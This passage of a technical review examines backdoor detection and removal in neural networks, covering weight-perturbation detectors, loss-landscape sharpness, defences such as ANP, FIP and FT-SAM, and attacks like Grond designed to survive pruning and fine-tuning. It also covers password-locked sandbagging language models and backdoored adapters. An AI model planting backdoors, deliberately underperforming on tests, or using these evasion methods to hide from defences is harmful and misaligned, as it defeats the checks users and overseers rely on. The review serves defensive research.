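A generative model can misbehave in many more ways than a classifier, so a targeted search has to assume what the hidden behaviour might be. Zeng and colleagues looked for backdoors that make a model write toxic text when a particular name or phrase appears. Their method, CLIBE, perturbs the weights to make the output more toxic, using a separate toxicity classifier as a guide. It flagged 152 of 160 backdoored models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. It had no false positives for four of the five model types and a 5 per cent false positive rate for the fifth.

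Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used random weight noise to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test. Two of their models were fine-tuned to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, which works much like a trigger. The researchers tried five random patterns of noise at a range of strengths and kept the best score from each. Without the password, noise raised one model's score on school mathematics fivefold and the other's score on hazardous knowledge about threefold. With the password, noise improved the scores by at most 1 per cent.

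This looks like activating a backdoor without its trigger, but the mechanism may be different. The model had the ability before it was locked, and the noise may disrupt the later training to answer badly. In an image backdoor, the attacker added the hidden behaviour, and random weight noise rarely activates it.

In later tests, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also found that such noise does not specifically identify deliberate sandbagging. Models improved roughly in proportion to how far they had fallen below the original model's performance, whether or not they were locked, so a model that underperformed for innocent reasons could look suspicious too.

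Other detectors examine the weights without perturbing them. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) studied adapters, small weight updates that people share to customise a language model. They calculated 20 statistics for each adapter and trained a simple classifier to separate clean adapters from poisoned ones. The classifier was correct on every test adapter for three model families. The poisoned adapters therefore had recognisable weights, but this does not show that they made the models more sensitive to perturbation.

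Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, came closer to measuring sensitivity. They trained about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and looked for ways to tell planted triggers from jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safety training without a backdoor. Their measure starts with a score B for how strongly the model represents a behaviour such as refusal. They then consider the matrix

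M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

where θ is the weights in the last few layers and x is the input. It describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on B. The size of M, measured by its largest singular value, usually fell more for planted triggers than for jailbreaks. Among inputs that produced the unwanted behaviour, keeping only those that reduced this value by at least 20 per cent removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

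Like IBD-PSC, this method compares inputs within one model. It needs a list of candidate triggers and does not measure how much the output changes when the weights change, so it does not directly test the 2021 finding.

Hughes and colleagues also used pruning to test whether backdoors are confined to a small part of a language model. For backdoors that stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, removing half of the attention heads reduced the average ASR from about 21 to 10 per cent, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers negative in tone were harder to separate from ordinary abilities. Removing half of the heads, or half of another type of layer, reduced their ASR from 46 to about 26 per cent, with a similar loss of general knowledge. Pruning 90 per cent raised the ASR to between 61 and 81 per cent, although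 by then the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test. These results suggest that some language-model backdoors are too widely distributed for pruning to remove cleanly. They do not show how well ANP would work on language models, because Hughes and colleagues did not choose what to remove by its sensitivity.

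## Measurements of the loss landscape

ANP and the detectors that followed it perturb neurons and observe the effect. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) argue that the whole network's weights end up in a sharper minimum of the loss after training on poisoned data than after training on clean data. They describe their study as the first to link backdoors to the smoothness of the loss. Wu and Wang's finding about neurons could be true even if the claim about sharper minima were false.

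A minimum is a setting of the weights where no small change lowers the loss. It is sharp if the loss rises quickly as the weights move away, and flat if the loss rises slowly. Researchers measure sharpness in several ways, and whether a backdoored network's minimum is sharp or flat depends on the measure and on the images used to compute the loss.

### Measures of sharpness

Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in the loss within a fixed distance of the trained weights:

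S(w) = max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) − L(w),

where w is the weights, v is the change to them, ρ is the largest distance allowed, and L is the average loss on some set of images. Magnitude-aware sharpness limits each weight's change relative to that weight's own size:

S_mag(w) = max over ‖v / w‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) − L(w).

Here v / w means that each weight's change is divided by the weight, so a weight of 2 can move twice as far as a weight of 1. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) give both definitions in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* and leave the choice of norm open. Under the maximum norm, which is the largest relative change, ρ = 0.1 lets every weight change by up to 10 per cent. Under the Euclidean norm, ρ limits the combined size of the relative changes, so many weights can change a little or a few can change more.

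Other measures come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which describes how the loss curves at a single point. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the most steeply curving direction, and its trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. At a minimum, moving the weights a very small distance r raises the loss by at most about ½ λ_max r². The largest eigenvalue therefore approximates worst-case sharpness when ρ is tiny, but it may poorly predict the effect of changing weights by 10 or 30 per cent.

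### How rescaling can make a minimum look flat

Suppose a network multiplies its input by its only two weights, a and b, and should return the input unchanged. It is correct whenever ab = 1. For an input of 1 and a loss of ½(ab − 1)², the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at any minimum is a² + b². This is about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, but 2 when a = b = 1. Both networks compute the same function, but the first looks about fifty times as sharp.

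A supply-chain attacker could rescale adjacent layers of a ReLU network in the same way, making a sharp minimum look flat without changing the network's outputs. Magnitude-aware sharpness avoids this weakness because it perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. In the two-weight network, raising both weights by 10 per cent multiplies the output by 1.21 whatever the values of a and b.

Batch normalisation causes a similar problem without any attacker. Doubling the weights that feed straight into a batch normalisation layer leaves its output unchanged but divides the curvature along those weights by four. The size of the weights depends partly on the learning rate, the length of training and any penalty on large weights, so Hessian eigenvalues are hard to compare between networks trained in different ways.

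### From sensitive neurons to sharpness

An adversarial neuron perturbation scales a neuron's weights together and changes no weight or bias by more than a fraction ε of its own value. Every such perturbation is therefore among the changes that magnitude-aware sharpness considers, if ρ = ε and the norm is the maximum norm. Searching a larger set of changes cannot lower the maximum, so

rise found by the search ≤ largest rise from any neuron perturbation ≤ magnitude-aware sharpness.

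In networks with batch normalisation, each perturbed scale and shift is multiplied by its own factor. The largest rise in loss is therefore exactly the magnitude-aware sharpness of those parameters, with all other weights held fixed.

Wu and Wang's comparison uses error rates, which also set a lower bound on the loss. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is at least 0.69. A network that misclassifies half of the images therefore has an average loss of at least 0.35. If a small neuron perturbation causes many errors, the network has high magnitude-aware sharpness on clean images.

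The experiment gives only a lower bound on each network's sharpness, so it does not strictly prove that a backdoored network is sharper than a clean one. The clean network might be very sensitive to weight changes that no neuron perturbation can produce. For example, a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 that receives 1 from both inputs has a sum of zero. A neuron perturbation multiplies both weights by the same factor, which leaves the sum at zero, but changing them separately to 1.1 and −0.9 raises it to 0.2.

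High neuron sensitivity also does not imply a large λ_max. Rescaling the two-weight network reduces λ_max from 100 to 2 without changing the network's response to percentage changes in its weights.

### Curvature during training

To get separate evidence for their claim, Karim and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tracked λ_max for a clean network and for networks with four different backdoors. The difference was most visible after about 100 epochs, when clean accuracy and ASR had nearly levelled off and λ_max was much larger in all the backdoored networks than in the clean one. However, the learning rate in the backdoor training also fell by a factor of ten at epoch 100, so the timing alone does not link the higher curvature to learning the backdoor.

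The paper that introduced the defence FIP also reports measurements of the Hessian before and after removing backdoors. The table includes FIP and Trojan, an attack whose trigger is optimised to excite chosen neurons.

| Backdoor | λ_max before | Trace before | λ_max after ANP | Trace after ANP | λ_max after FIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 573.8 | 6,625.8 | 8.42 | 45.36 | 2.79 |
| Blend | 715.5 | 7,598.3 | 8.65 | 57.83 | 2.43 |
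| Trojan | 616.3 | 8,046.4 | 9.41 | 66.15 | 2.74 |
| Input-aware | 564.2 | 7,108.5 | 11.34 | 75.82 | 1.19 |

The eigenvalue fell about fifty-fold or more in every case. Karim and colleagues found the same pattern with BadNets in five other convolutional architectures, and with five attacks on a ResNet-34 trained on 12 ImageNet classes.

These differences are very large, but they depend on an unusual choice of labels. Karim and colleagues calculated the loss on training images, including triggered ones, and gave the triggered images their true labels. A backdoored network assigns almost all triggered images to the target class, so its confident predictions for them count as errors. Its weights are near a minimum of the loss for the labels it was trained on, but not for the true labels.

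The effect on the Hessian can be worked out for a single image. If z_k is the network's score for class k, p_k is the probability it gives that class, and y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, then

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ (p_k − y_k) ∇²z_k,

where J contains the first derivatives of the scores and ∇²z_k the second derivatives of each score. The label appears only in the sum at the end. Suppose the network is almost certain that a cat with a trigger is a plane. If the label is "plane", every difference p_k − y_k is close to zero and the sum nearly vanishes. If the label is "cat", the difference is about 1 for "plane" and −1 for "cat", and the sum can be large. Changing the label can therefore raise the measured curvature sharply while the weights stay the same.

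This probably also explains much of the fall after the backdoor is removed. Before any defence, the BadNets network classified none of its triggered images correctly. After FIP, it classified 86.82 per cent of them correctly, which removes most of the errors that contribute to the sum. The eigenvalues in the table may largely reflect whether the backdoor still works.

Karim and colleagues deliberately measured the loss against true labels. They reason that a trigger with the correct label is harmless because the network would learn to ignore it, and that the false label makes the training abnormal. Using true labels may therefore be a good way to expose the abnormality, but it does not measure sharpness at the minimum that training found. It also differs from the 2021 experiment, which used only clean images. The sample was also small, with 200 images per Hessian for CIFAR-10.

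### The theorem about smoothness

Karim and colleagues support their measurements with a theorem about the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient, which limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. They assume this constant is L_c for clean images and L_b for triggered images with true labels. Their Theorem 1 states that the constant for a backdoored network's overall loss is L_b, and L_c is smaller than L_b. Since the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant, they conclude that the theorem supports their claim about sharper minima.

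But the constant is only an upper limit on curvature. A loss with a curvature of 1 everywhere has a constant of 1. If another loss has a curvature of 0.1 at its minimum that rises to 10 far away, its constant is 10, although its minimum is ten times flatter than the first loss's.

The theorem cannot show which of two trained networks lies in a sharper minimum. Its constant covers every possible setting of the weights, so it depends on the network's design and the data, not on training. A clean ResNet-18 and a backdoored one have the same constant if they are tested on the same images with the same labels. L_c and L_b differ because they apply to different images.

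Even the inequality between L_c and L_b is not fully proved, because the argument compares gradients at only one pair of points, while a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst pair anywhere. At the backdoored weights, triggered images with true labels produce a large gradient. The argument assumes that a small change to the weights most involved in the backdoor makes the network ignore the trigger, which makes this gradient small and changes the gradient on clean images less.

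It is also uncertain whether a small weight change can disable the trigger, which the proof assumes without showing. Karim and colleagues cite Wu and Wang (2021) for the claim that a few weights are especially sensitive. But Wu and Wang found that small changes activate the backdoor on clean images, and they disabled it by removing neurons completely. Hou and colleagues' detector relies on predictions for triggered images staying stable when the weights change.

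### Clean and triggered images measured separately

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues calculated the Hessian for backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 networks, separately for clean and triggered images, using 1,024 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. The attacks poisoned 10 per cent of the training data.

On clean images, most of the backdoored networks were in fairly flat regions. The WaNet network was an exception, with a λ_max of 176.2, from which Wu and colleagues infer that a backdoor can affect how a network learns clean images. Another possible explanation is that the benchmark did not finish training this network, so it may not have settled into a minimum. A clean network trained on the same schedule would help separate the two effects.

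The loss on triggered images was even flatter than on clean images for SIG, Trojan and an attack with a low-frequency trigger, all of which use the same trigger for every image. But it could be very sharp for attacks whose trigger changes with the image, including WaNet and the input-aware attack. Wu and colleagues suggest that the flatter loss partly explains why fixed triggers work so well on new images.

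BadNets is an exception. It uses the same patch every time, yet its loss on triggered images was very sharp. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues call this perhaps their most confusing result. They suggest that the trigger strongly activates one path through the network, which makes some layers highly sensitive. Another possible explanation comes from their training curves, where the loss fell more slowly on BadNets images than on clean ones, probably because random cropping sometimes cut off the small patch. If a cat image labelled "plane" loses its patch, the network can fit it only by memorising it. This conflict might leave the network less settled on BadNets images than on other triggered images.

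Wu and Wang found in 2021 that a SIG network was more sensitive to neuron perturbation than clean networks, but in the benchmark SIG was one of the flatter attacks. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the two studies used different networks. They also fit the derivation above, since sensitive neurons do not require a large λ_max.

The two Hessian studies disagree about whether defences sharpen or flatten the loss. Wu and colleagues applied four defences to BadNets and Blend networks and reported that the loss became sharper on both clean and triggered images, especially after ANP and a method that unlearns suspected poisoned data. Karim and colleagues found that ANP made the loss far flatter.

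The labels could explain much of this disagreement. A network without its backdoor gets triggered images wrong if they keep the target label, but gets most of them right if they have their true labels. Wu and colleagues warn that the Hessian on triggered images makes no sense after a defence, because the network is no longer at a minimum for those images. The same objection applies to Karim and colleagues' figures from before the defence, since a network with a working backdoor is not at a minimum for triggered images with true labels.

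The loss on clean images was also sharper after ANP, which the labels cannot explain. A likely reason is that ANP removes neurons without retraining the rest, which moves the network away from its original minimum. ANP still removes most BadNets backdoors, which suggests that a network can lose its backdoor without moving to a flatter region.

### Directional sharpness

Tan and colleagues argue that sharpness measured at a single point can miss a backdoor, because averaging over the whole dataset hides opposing effects from different images. If one image pushes a weight up by 1 and another pushes it down by 1, the average push is zero. They propose directional sharpness, which measures how a network reacts to a short series of disturbances.

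The disturbances come from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that updates the weights using the gradient at perturbed weights, as Wu, Xia and Wang did in 2020, but on ordinary images. Tan and colleagues apply ten such steps to a finished network, each with a new batch of 16 training images. At step t they record

r_t = s_t² / L_t,

where s_t is the estimated sharpness on that batch and L_t is the loss. Directional sharpness is the standard deviation of log r_t over the ten steps. It is low if the network reacts in much the same way each time.

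They compared this with a static measure, calculated once on the whole clean training set. Each ratio below is the clean network's value divided by the backdoored network's value, so 1 means no difference and a small number means the measure separates the two networks well. All the attacks on image classifiers poisoned 1 per cent of CIFAR-10.

| Network and backdoor | Static ratio | Directional ratio |
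|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, BadNets | 0.587 | 0.061 |
| ResNet-18, BadNets | 0.972 | 0.253 |
| ResNet-18, sharpness-aware poisoning | 0.217 | 0.016 |
| Small GPT-2-style language model | 0.630 | 0.053 |

The static measure was almost the same for the clean ResNet-18 and the one backdoored with BadNets, but directional sharpness was about four times as high in the backdoored network. The backdoored VGG-16 had about sixteen times the directional sharpness of its clean counterpart. Clean accuracy was nearly equal within each pair.

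The static measure in this comparison is the length of the gradient with each entry multiplied by the size of its weight. It is a quick estimate of magnitude-aware sharpness, but the gradient is zero at an exact minimum, however steeply the loss rises nearby. Its failure on ResNet-18 therefore doesn't show that a full search for the worst perturbation, or the Hessian, would also fail.

Tan and colleagues also prove how much the full average can hide. If G is the average squared length of the gradients for single images, the squared sharpness on a batch of B images exceeds the squared sharpness on the full dataset by, on average, about

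ρ² × G × (1 − c) / B,

provided that B is much smaller than the dataset. Here c is the coherence of the gradients, the squared length of the average gradient divided by G. It is close to 1 when the images push the weights in the same direction and close to 0 when they cancel out. Tan and colleagues assume that backdoors and other training faults lead to low coherence. But at any exact minimum the average gradient is zero, so c is zero in a clean network too, unless every image has a gradient of zero. For the formula to separate the two networks near a minimum, the backdoored one would also need larger gradients for single images.

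A high value can have causes other than a backdoor. Mislabelling 1 per cent of the training images gave a directional ratio of 0.122, and training on images with a coloured square that revealed the label gave 0.084. Two clean VGG-16 networks differed about fivefold, with a value of 5.711 after ordinary training and 1.123 after training with SAM, a larger gap than BadNets produced in ResNet-18. Tan and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with models of known quality from the same kind of task, and those models would also need to cover the likely training methods.

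The choice of data may also have helped the measure. The clean network was trained on every image in the clean training set, but the backdoored one was trained on 1 per cent of them only in poisoned form. Ten batches of 16 contain 1.6 of these images on average. A network usually has a higher loss on images it wasn't trained on, so one of them could disturb an otherwise steady series. Training the clean network without the same images would show how much this contributes. The ratios also come from individual pairs of networks, with no measure of how much they would vary between training runs.

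### Removing backdoors by flattening the loss

If a backdoor depends on a sharp minimum, moving the network to a flatter region should weaken it. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) introduced FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the network on clean images with a magnitude-aware form of SAM. But their reason for using it had more to do with the size of the weights than with sharpness.

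Zhu and colleagues first asked why ordinary fine-tuning often fails. They fine-tuned a Blend network for 100 epochs on 5 per cent of the clean training data, which reduced the ASR only from 97.71 to 82.22 per cent. The network already classified the clean images well, so the gradients were tiny and the weights hardly moved. They found that neurons with a high trigger-activated change tended to have large weights, so they wanted a form of fine-tuning that would change large weights the most.

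FT-SAM looks for weights that minimise

max over ‖v / w‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v),

which is the ordinary loss plus the magnitude-aware sharpness. At each step it approximates the worst change by

v = ρ × w²∇L / ‖w∇L‖,

where the products are taken weight by weight. If two weights have the same gradient and one is twice as large, the larger one moves four times as far. FT-SAM then calculates the gradient at w + v and uses it to update w. Zhu and colleagues set ρ to 2 on CIFAR-10, with the Euclidean norm. That is enough to change 400 weights by 10 per cent each, or all 11 million weights of a ResNet-18 by about 0.06 per cent.

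The table shows their average results, in per cent, for ten backdoors on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet. The network was PreAct-ResNet18, and each defence had 5 per cent of the clean training data.

| Defence | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, Tiny ImageNet | Clean accuracy, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.71 | 91.24 | 89.64 | 56.35 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.81 | 91.83 | 41.76 | 55.75 |
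| ANP | 30.12 | 90.80 | 14.05 | 42.27 |
| FT-SAM | 2.47 | 92.10 | 1.16 | 52.18 |

FT-SAM also removed backdoors that ANP had missed. After ANP alone, the Blend backdoor still had an ASR of 57.38 per cent. Adding ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 42.28 per cent, and adding FT-SAM instead reduced it to 2.57 per cent.

Karim and colleagues' defence, Fisher Information guided Purification (FIP), penalises curvature more directly. It fine-tunes the network to minimise

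L(w) + η Tr(F) + (κ / 2) Σ F̄_i (w_i − w̄_i)²,

where w̄ is the original weights and η and κ set the strength of the two penalties. F is the Fisher information matrix, and its trace is the average squared length of the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label. This is much cheaper to calculate than the Hessian's trace and approximates it under certain conditions. The last term discourages changes to weights that matter for clean images, with F̄_i as the measure of how much weight i matters.

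To save time, the standard version of FIP adjusts only the singular values of each layer's weight matrix. In one example, this reduces the number of values to tune from 819,200 to 256. Across 14 backdoors on CIFAR-10, FIP reduced the average ASR by 95.86 points and clean accuracy by 2.28 points, compared with 94.29 and 4.53 points for FT-SAM.

Both defences work well, but their success does not show that sharpness caused the backdoor or kept it in place. FT-SAM also shrinks large weights and moves the network further from its starting point than ordinary fine-tuning does, and either change could remove a backdoor even if flatness had no effect. To separate these effects, researchers could fine-tune a second copy of the network so that its weights move as far and shrink as much, but without seeking a flat region.

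Karim and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind by removing the curvature penalty from FIP. Across eight backdoors, the average ASR was 1.5 per cent with the penalty and 4.6 per cent without it. All eight had started at 98 per cent or more, so the rest of the method produced most of the reduction, but the penalty lowered the ASR further for every backdoor.

How much ordinary fine-tuning contributes is unclear because the two studies disagree. Karim and colleagues report that it reduced the attack success rate for Blend to 4.81 per cent. Zhu and colleagues report 82.22 per cent after fine-tuning with the same dataset, network design, poisoning rate and initial learning rate. Three of Karim and colleagues' seven CIFAR-10 figures for ordinary fine-tuning match their ANP figures to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. If ordinary fine-tuning does remove these backdoors, FT-SAM's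 success is weak evidence about the effect of sharpness. If it does not, something about FT-SAM makes a large difference, but this could be the change in weight size rather than sharpness.

Karim and colleagues also penalised curvature while planting a BadNets backdoor. The strongest penalty reduced the attack success rate from 100 to 76.04 per cent and clean accuracy from 92.96 to 91.68 per cent. Flatness therefore seems to make this backdoor harder to learn, but it did not prevent the attack from working on most triggered images.

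## Tests with attacks designed to hide the sensitivity

Most of the attacks so far hide the trigger, or the internal features it produces, and leave the weights as training sets them. An attacker who knows that defenders perturb and prune neurons can also try to shape the weights. Researchers have tried spreading the backdoor over many neurons, moving it to a flatter region of the loss, and writing it into the weights by hand. These methods often make the backdoor harder to remove, but it is much less clear whether any of them stops small weight changes from activating it, because the tests mostly measure whether the trigger still works after a defence.

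### How Grond spreads a backdoor

Xu and Koffas designed Grond, a supply-chain attack, to survive parameter-space defences. Its trigger is a faint perturbation that is the same for every image. The attacker optimises it on a separate clean network to push images towards the target class. Grond is a clean-label attack because the attacker adds the trigger only to training images that already belong to that class.

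The other part of Grond is a training step called Adversarial Backdoor Injection, which borrows from the pruning defence CLP. After every epoch, it takes the channels that CLP would remove, those with unusually high Lipschitz bounds, and replaces their weights with the layer's average. (When Xu and Koffas set the weights to zero instead, training failed to converge.) The network then has to relearn whatever those channels did, and the step resets any channel that becomes prominent again. By the end of training, many neurons each carry a small part of the backdoor.

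The step trains the network against CLP's measure. It does not use ANP's measure, which is how much the loss on clean images rises when the neurons are perturbed. Grond's results against ANP therefore show whether a backdoor hidden from one measure of prominence is also hidden from another.

### Results against pruning

Xu and Koffas tested Grond with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions as the twelve ordinary attacks, and also at lower poisoning rates. All figures are percentages.

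| Training data poisoned | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after ANP | ASR before | ASR after ANP | ASR after CLP | ASR after RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.43 | 91.43 | 98.04 | 94.01 | 87.89 | 85.22 |
| 1 | 94.26 | 92.94 | 93.51 | 91.48 | 87.56 | 94.87 |
| 0.5 | 94.36 | 93.87 | 92.91 | 84.04 | 86.82 | 84.63 |

Among the ordinary attacks, Adap-Blend had resisted ANP best, with an ASR of 67.73 per cent. Grond resisted ANP much better than that at every poisoning rate. At the two higher rates, it even resisted ANP better than it resisted CLP, the defence whose measure it trains against.

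A defender who knew the trigger would not do much better than ANP. Removing the neurons that react most to the real trigger had disabled ten ordinary backdoors with little damage to the networks, but it reduced clean accuracy on a Grond network. This result is stronger evidence than ANP's failure that the backdoor is spread out, because it does not depend on how ANP finds neurons.

### What the training step contributes

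To isolate the effect of the training step, Xu and Koffas trained networks with Grond's trigger but without the step. On the newer convolutional network InceptionNeXt, the backdoor survived FT-SAM only when they included the step. FT-SAM left the ASR at 92.02 per cent with the step and 2.37 per cent without it. CLP failed in both cases, leaving the ASR at about 97 per cent.

This comparison leaves out ANP, but comparing Grond with AdvDoor offers a rough substitute, because in these experiments AdvDoor used the same trigger and target class without the training step. ANP reduced AdvDoor's ASR to 28.83 per cent, compared with 94.01 per cent for Grond. The two attacks may differ in other ways, such as which images they poison, so the training step may not account for the whole gap.

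Adding the step to other attacks and running ANP again gives better evidence. The ASR after ANP rose markedly for BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend, but only slightly for WaNet, Bpp and the input-aware attack. BadNets is the most informative case because its patch has nothing in common with the target class and ANP normally removes its backdoor almost completely. An attacker who controls training can therefore protect even a simple backdoor from ANP, without making the trigger from features of the target class.

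Xu and Koffas explain the three exceptions by their conjecture about subtle triggers, but the conjecture fits the input-aware attack poorly. A more likely reason for that exception is that the network must also learn to ignore triggers made for other images. Making such a fine distinction may require dedicated neurons, which would be hard to replace with many weak responses.

### Does Grond remove the sensitivity?

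A Grond network as a whole could still be just as sensitive to weight perturbation even though ANP fails on it, because the sensitivity may be spread over many neurons. Suppose a perturbation makes each of five backdoor neurons add 2 points to the target class's score, for a total of 10. If the attacker spreads the backdoor over 100 neurons that each add 0.1 points, the same perturbation still adds 10 points. But removing any one neuron now prevents only 0.1 points of that increase, so ANP is less likely to give it a low mask.

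Xu and Koffas came closest to testing this when they added noise to the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation, which Wu and Wang had also perturbed. They compared a clean network with a Grond network:

| Noise limit | Accuracy of clean network (%) | Clean accuracy of Grond network (%) | ASR of Grond network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.76 | 94.16 | 98.04 |
| 0.1 | 94.54 | 93.88 | 97.99 |
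| 0.2 | 93.82 | 93.18 | 96.22 |
| 0.3 | 91.21 | 90.05 | 99.08 |
| 0.4 | 85.65 | 88.33 | 99.42 |
| 0.5 | 82.43 | 84.30 | 99.74 |

At a perturbation limit of 0.4, the clean network lost 9.1 points of accuracy and the Grond network lost 5.8. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one at every limit. Xu and Koffas take the Grond result as evidence that the attack is stealthy in parameter space.

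However, Xu and Koffas do not say whether they optimised the noise or drew it at random. The modest loss of accuracy suggests that it was random, because a search for the worst change within such wide limits would probably do far more damage. Random noise is a weak test, because Ren and colleagues found that simple weight noise typically fails to activate ordinary backdoors too. A BadNets network might have done just as well, but they did not include one for comparison.

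They also did not count how many clean images the noisy network assigned to the target class. The high ASR does not settle this, since a network that drifted towards the target class would also assign more triggered images to it. The accuracy figures only set an upper limit. At 0.4, the Grond network misclassified 1,167 of the 10,000 test images. If it labelled all of them "bird", the target class, that would be 13 per cent of the images from other classes. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 130 images would be labelled "bird". Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these cases, so the test does not show whether errors still favour the target class.

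IBD-PSC, the detector that scales up batch normalisation and flags images whose classification stays stable, provides indirect evidence. For BadNets and Blend, a randomly chosen triggered image scored higher than a clean one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. For Grond, this happened 57, 6 and 11 per cent of the time at poisoning rates of 5, 1 and 0.5 per cent. The detector flagged none of Grond's triggered images at any of these poisoning rates.

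IBD-PSC is meant to scale enough layers to make the network misclassify most clean images. If the network had assigned those images to Grond's target class, it would have kept triggered images in that class too, and their predictions would have looked stable. Amplifying whole layers therefore does not seem to activate Grond's backdoor, which suggests that the attack removes at least one simple form of the sensitivity. A search that adjusts every channel separately might still activate it.

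A defender could also use the low scores. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, triggered images were less stable than clean ones about 94 per cent of the time, so flagging the least stable images might work even though flagging the most stable ones fails. But the defender would need to know which version of the test to use, and at 5 per cent neither would work well.

### Was BAN tested on Grond?

BAN would be a more direct test, because it optimises the neuron perturbation and then checks whether predictions concentrate in one class. But Xu and Koffas did not include it among the 17 defences they ran, even though all four people who wrote the Grond paper had also worked on BAN. The five detectors they used to check whole networks try to reconstruct the trigger, and none flagged more than 5 of the 20 Grond networks at any poisoning rate.

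*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study that shares two authors with the Grond paper, includes BAN in its evaluation of ten attacks. It treats BAN as a method for reconstructing triggers and reports how defence results correlate with various measures of stealth. The results for individual attacks are in a supplement, so the paper itself does not settle whether BAN's perturbation exposes Grond.

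The paper's other measurements confirm that Grond hides its backdoor well from CLP's measure. On CIFAR-10, the highest Lipschitz bound was 3.60 in a Grond network, 6.09 in a clean one and 6.59 in a BadNets one. Grond's training step is designed to lower this bound, so the low value is little evidence about sensitivity to perturbation. A defender who knows the normal range might be able to detect Grond by looking for unusually low values, but this would not work on Tiny ImageNet, where the Grond network's value was slightly higher than the clean network's.

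Grond was also less effective in this study than in the original. Its attack success rate was 92.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 but 76.3 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, 60.2 per cent on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and 58.7 per cent on CIFAR-100. Tajalli and colleagues warn that a backdoor can look stealthy only because the network never learned it properly. They also argue that evading a defence does not prove that a backdoor has left no trace.

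*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, describes Grond as stealthy in its trigger, its internal features and its weights. The later measurements support the more modest claim that Grond had the smallest traces in the weights and the best balance overall, but other attacks did better on the trigger and internal features. Such comparisons are rare, since *SoK* found that only 9 of 183 papers reported any results on the stealth of the attacks they tested.

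### Defences that still work on Grond

Fine-tuning can change every weight, so it does not depend on finding a few prominent neurons. But on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, even FT-SAM, the most effective of five fine-tuning defences, left Grond with an ASR of at least 76.92 per cent. Results varied more on other networks. The table shows the ASR in per cent after FT-SAM and after I-BAU, which fine-tunes the network to resist misleading changes to its input images.

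| Backdoored network | Network used to make the trigger | ASR before | After FT-SAM | After I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ResNet-18 | 95.31 | 78.42 | 14.53 |
| VGG16 | VGG16 | 90.10 | 95.14 | 76.51 |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | 95.62 | 23.88 | 48.14 |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 | 81.07 | 16.91 | 54.76 |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | ResNet-18 | 91.83 | 2.17 | 91.67 |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | InceptionNeXt-Tiny | 96.24 | 90.14 | 97.21 |

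The defences reduced clean accuracy only slightly where they worked. FT-SAM reduced the clean accuracy of the second DenseNet-121 from 92.38 to 91.10 per cent, and I-BAU reduced that of the first VGG16 from 92.69 to 90.10 per cent.

Some of these successes depend on how the attacker made the trigger. The lowest figures for VGG16 and InceptionNeXt-Tiny come from triggers made on a different type of network, a mismatch that a supply-chain attacker could avoid. On DenseNet-121, FT-SAM worked well with either trigger. Grond's survival therefore depends partly on the network's design, but a defender cannot rely on this, because without the trigger they cannot measure the ASR to check whether the defence has worked.

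Changing the labels or the targets also weakened Grond. In an all-to-all version, CLP left the ASR between 77.29 and 90.34 per cent, but FT-SAM reduced it to 15.77 per cent or less at all three poisoning rates. In a dirty-label version with a single target class, FT-SAM reduced the ASR to zero at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent but left it at 99.04 per cent at 0.5 per cent. Resistance to pruning is therefore partly separate from resistance to fine-tuning.

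Xu and Koffas also adapted the training step to transformers by treating each attention head as a neuron. Across four vision transformers and two datasets, none of the three fine-tuning defences reduced the ASR below 85 per cent. They suspect that backdoors are easier to hide in larger networks. They did not train the transformers without the step, so it is unknown how much the step contributed to this result.

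### Moving the backdoor to a flat region

Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor because networks tend to forget earlier training when they learn from new data. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) uses methods from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones, to counter this forgetting.

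The attack has two stages. First, the network is trained on clean and poisoned images with SAM, which favours flat regions of the loss. It is then trained gently on clean images alone, usually with a constraint that protects what it learned in the first stage. This second stage imitates a fine-tuning defence, so that later fine-tuning changes little.

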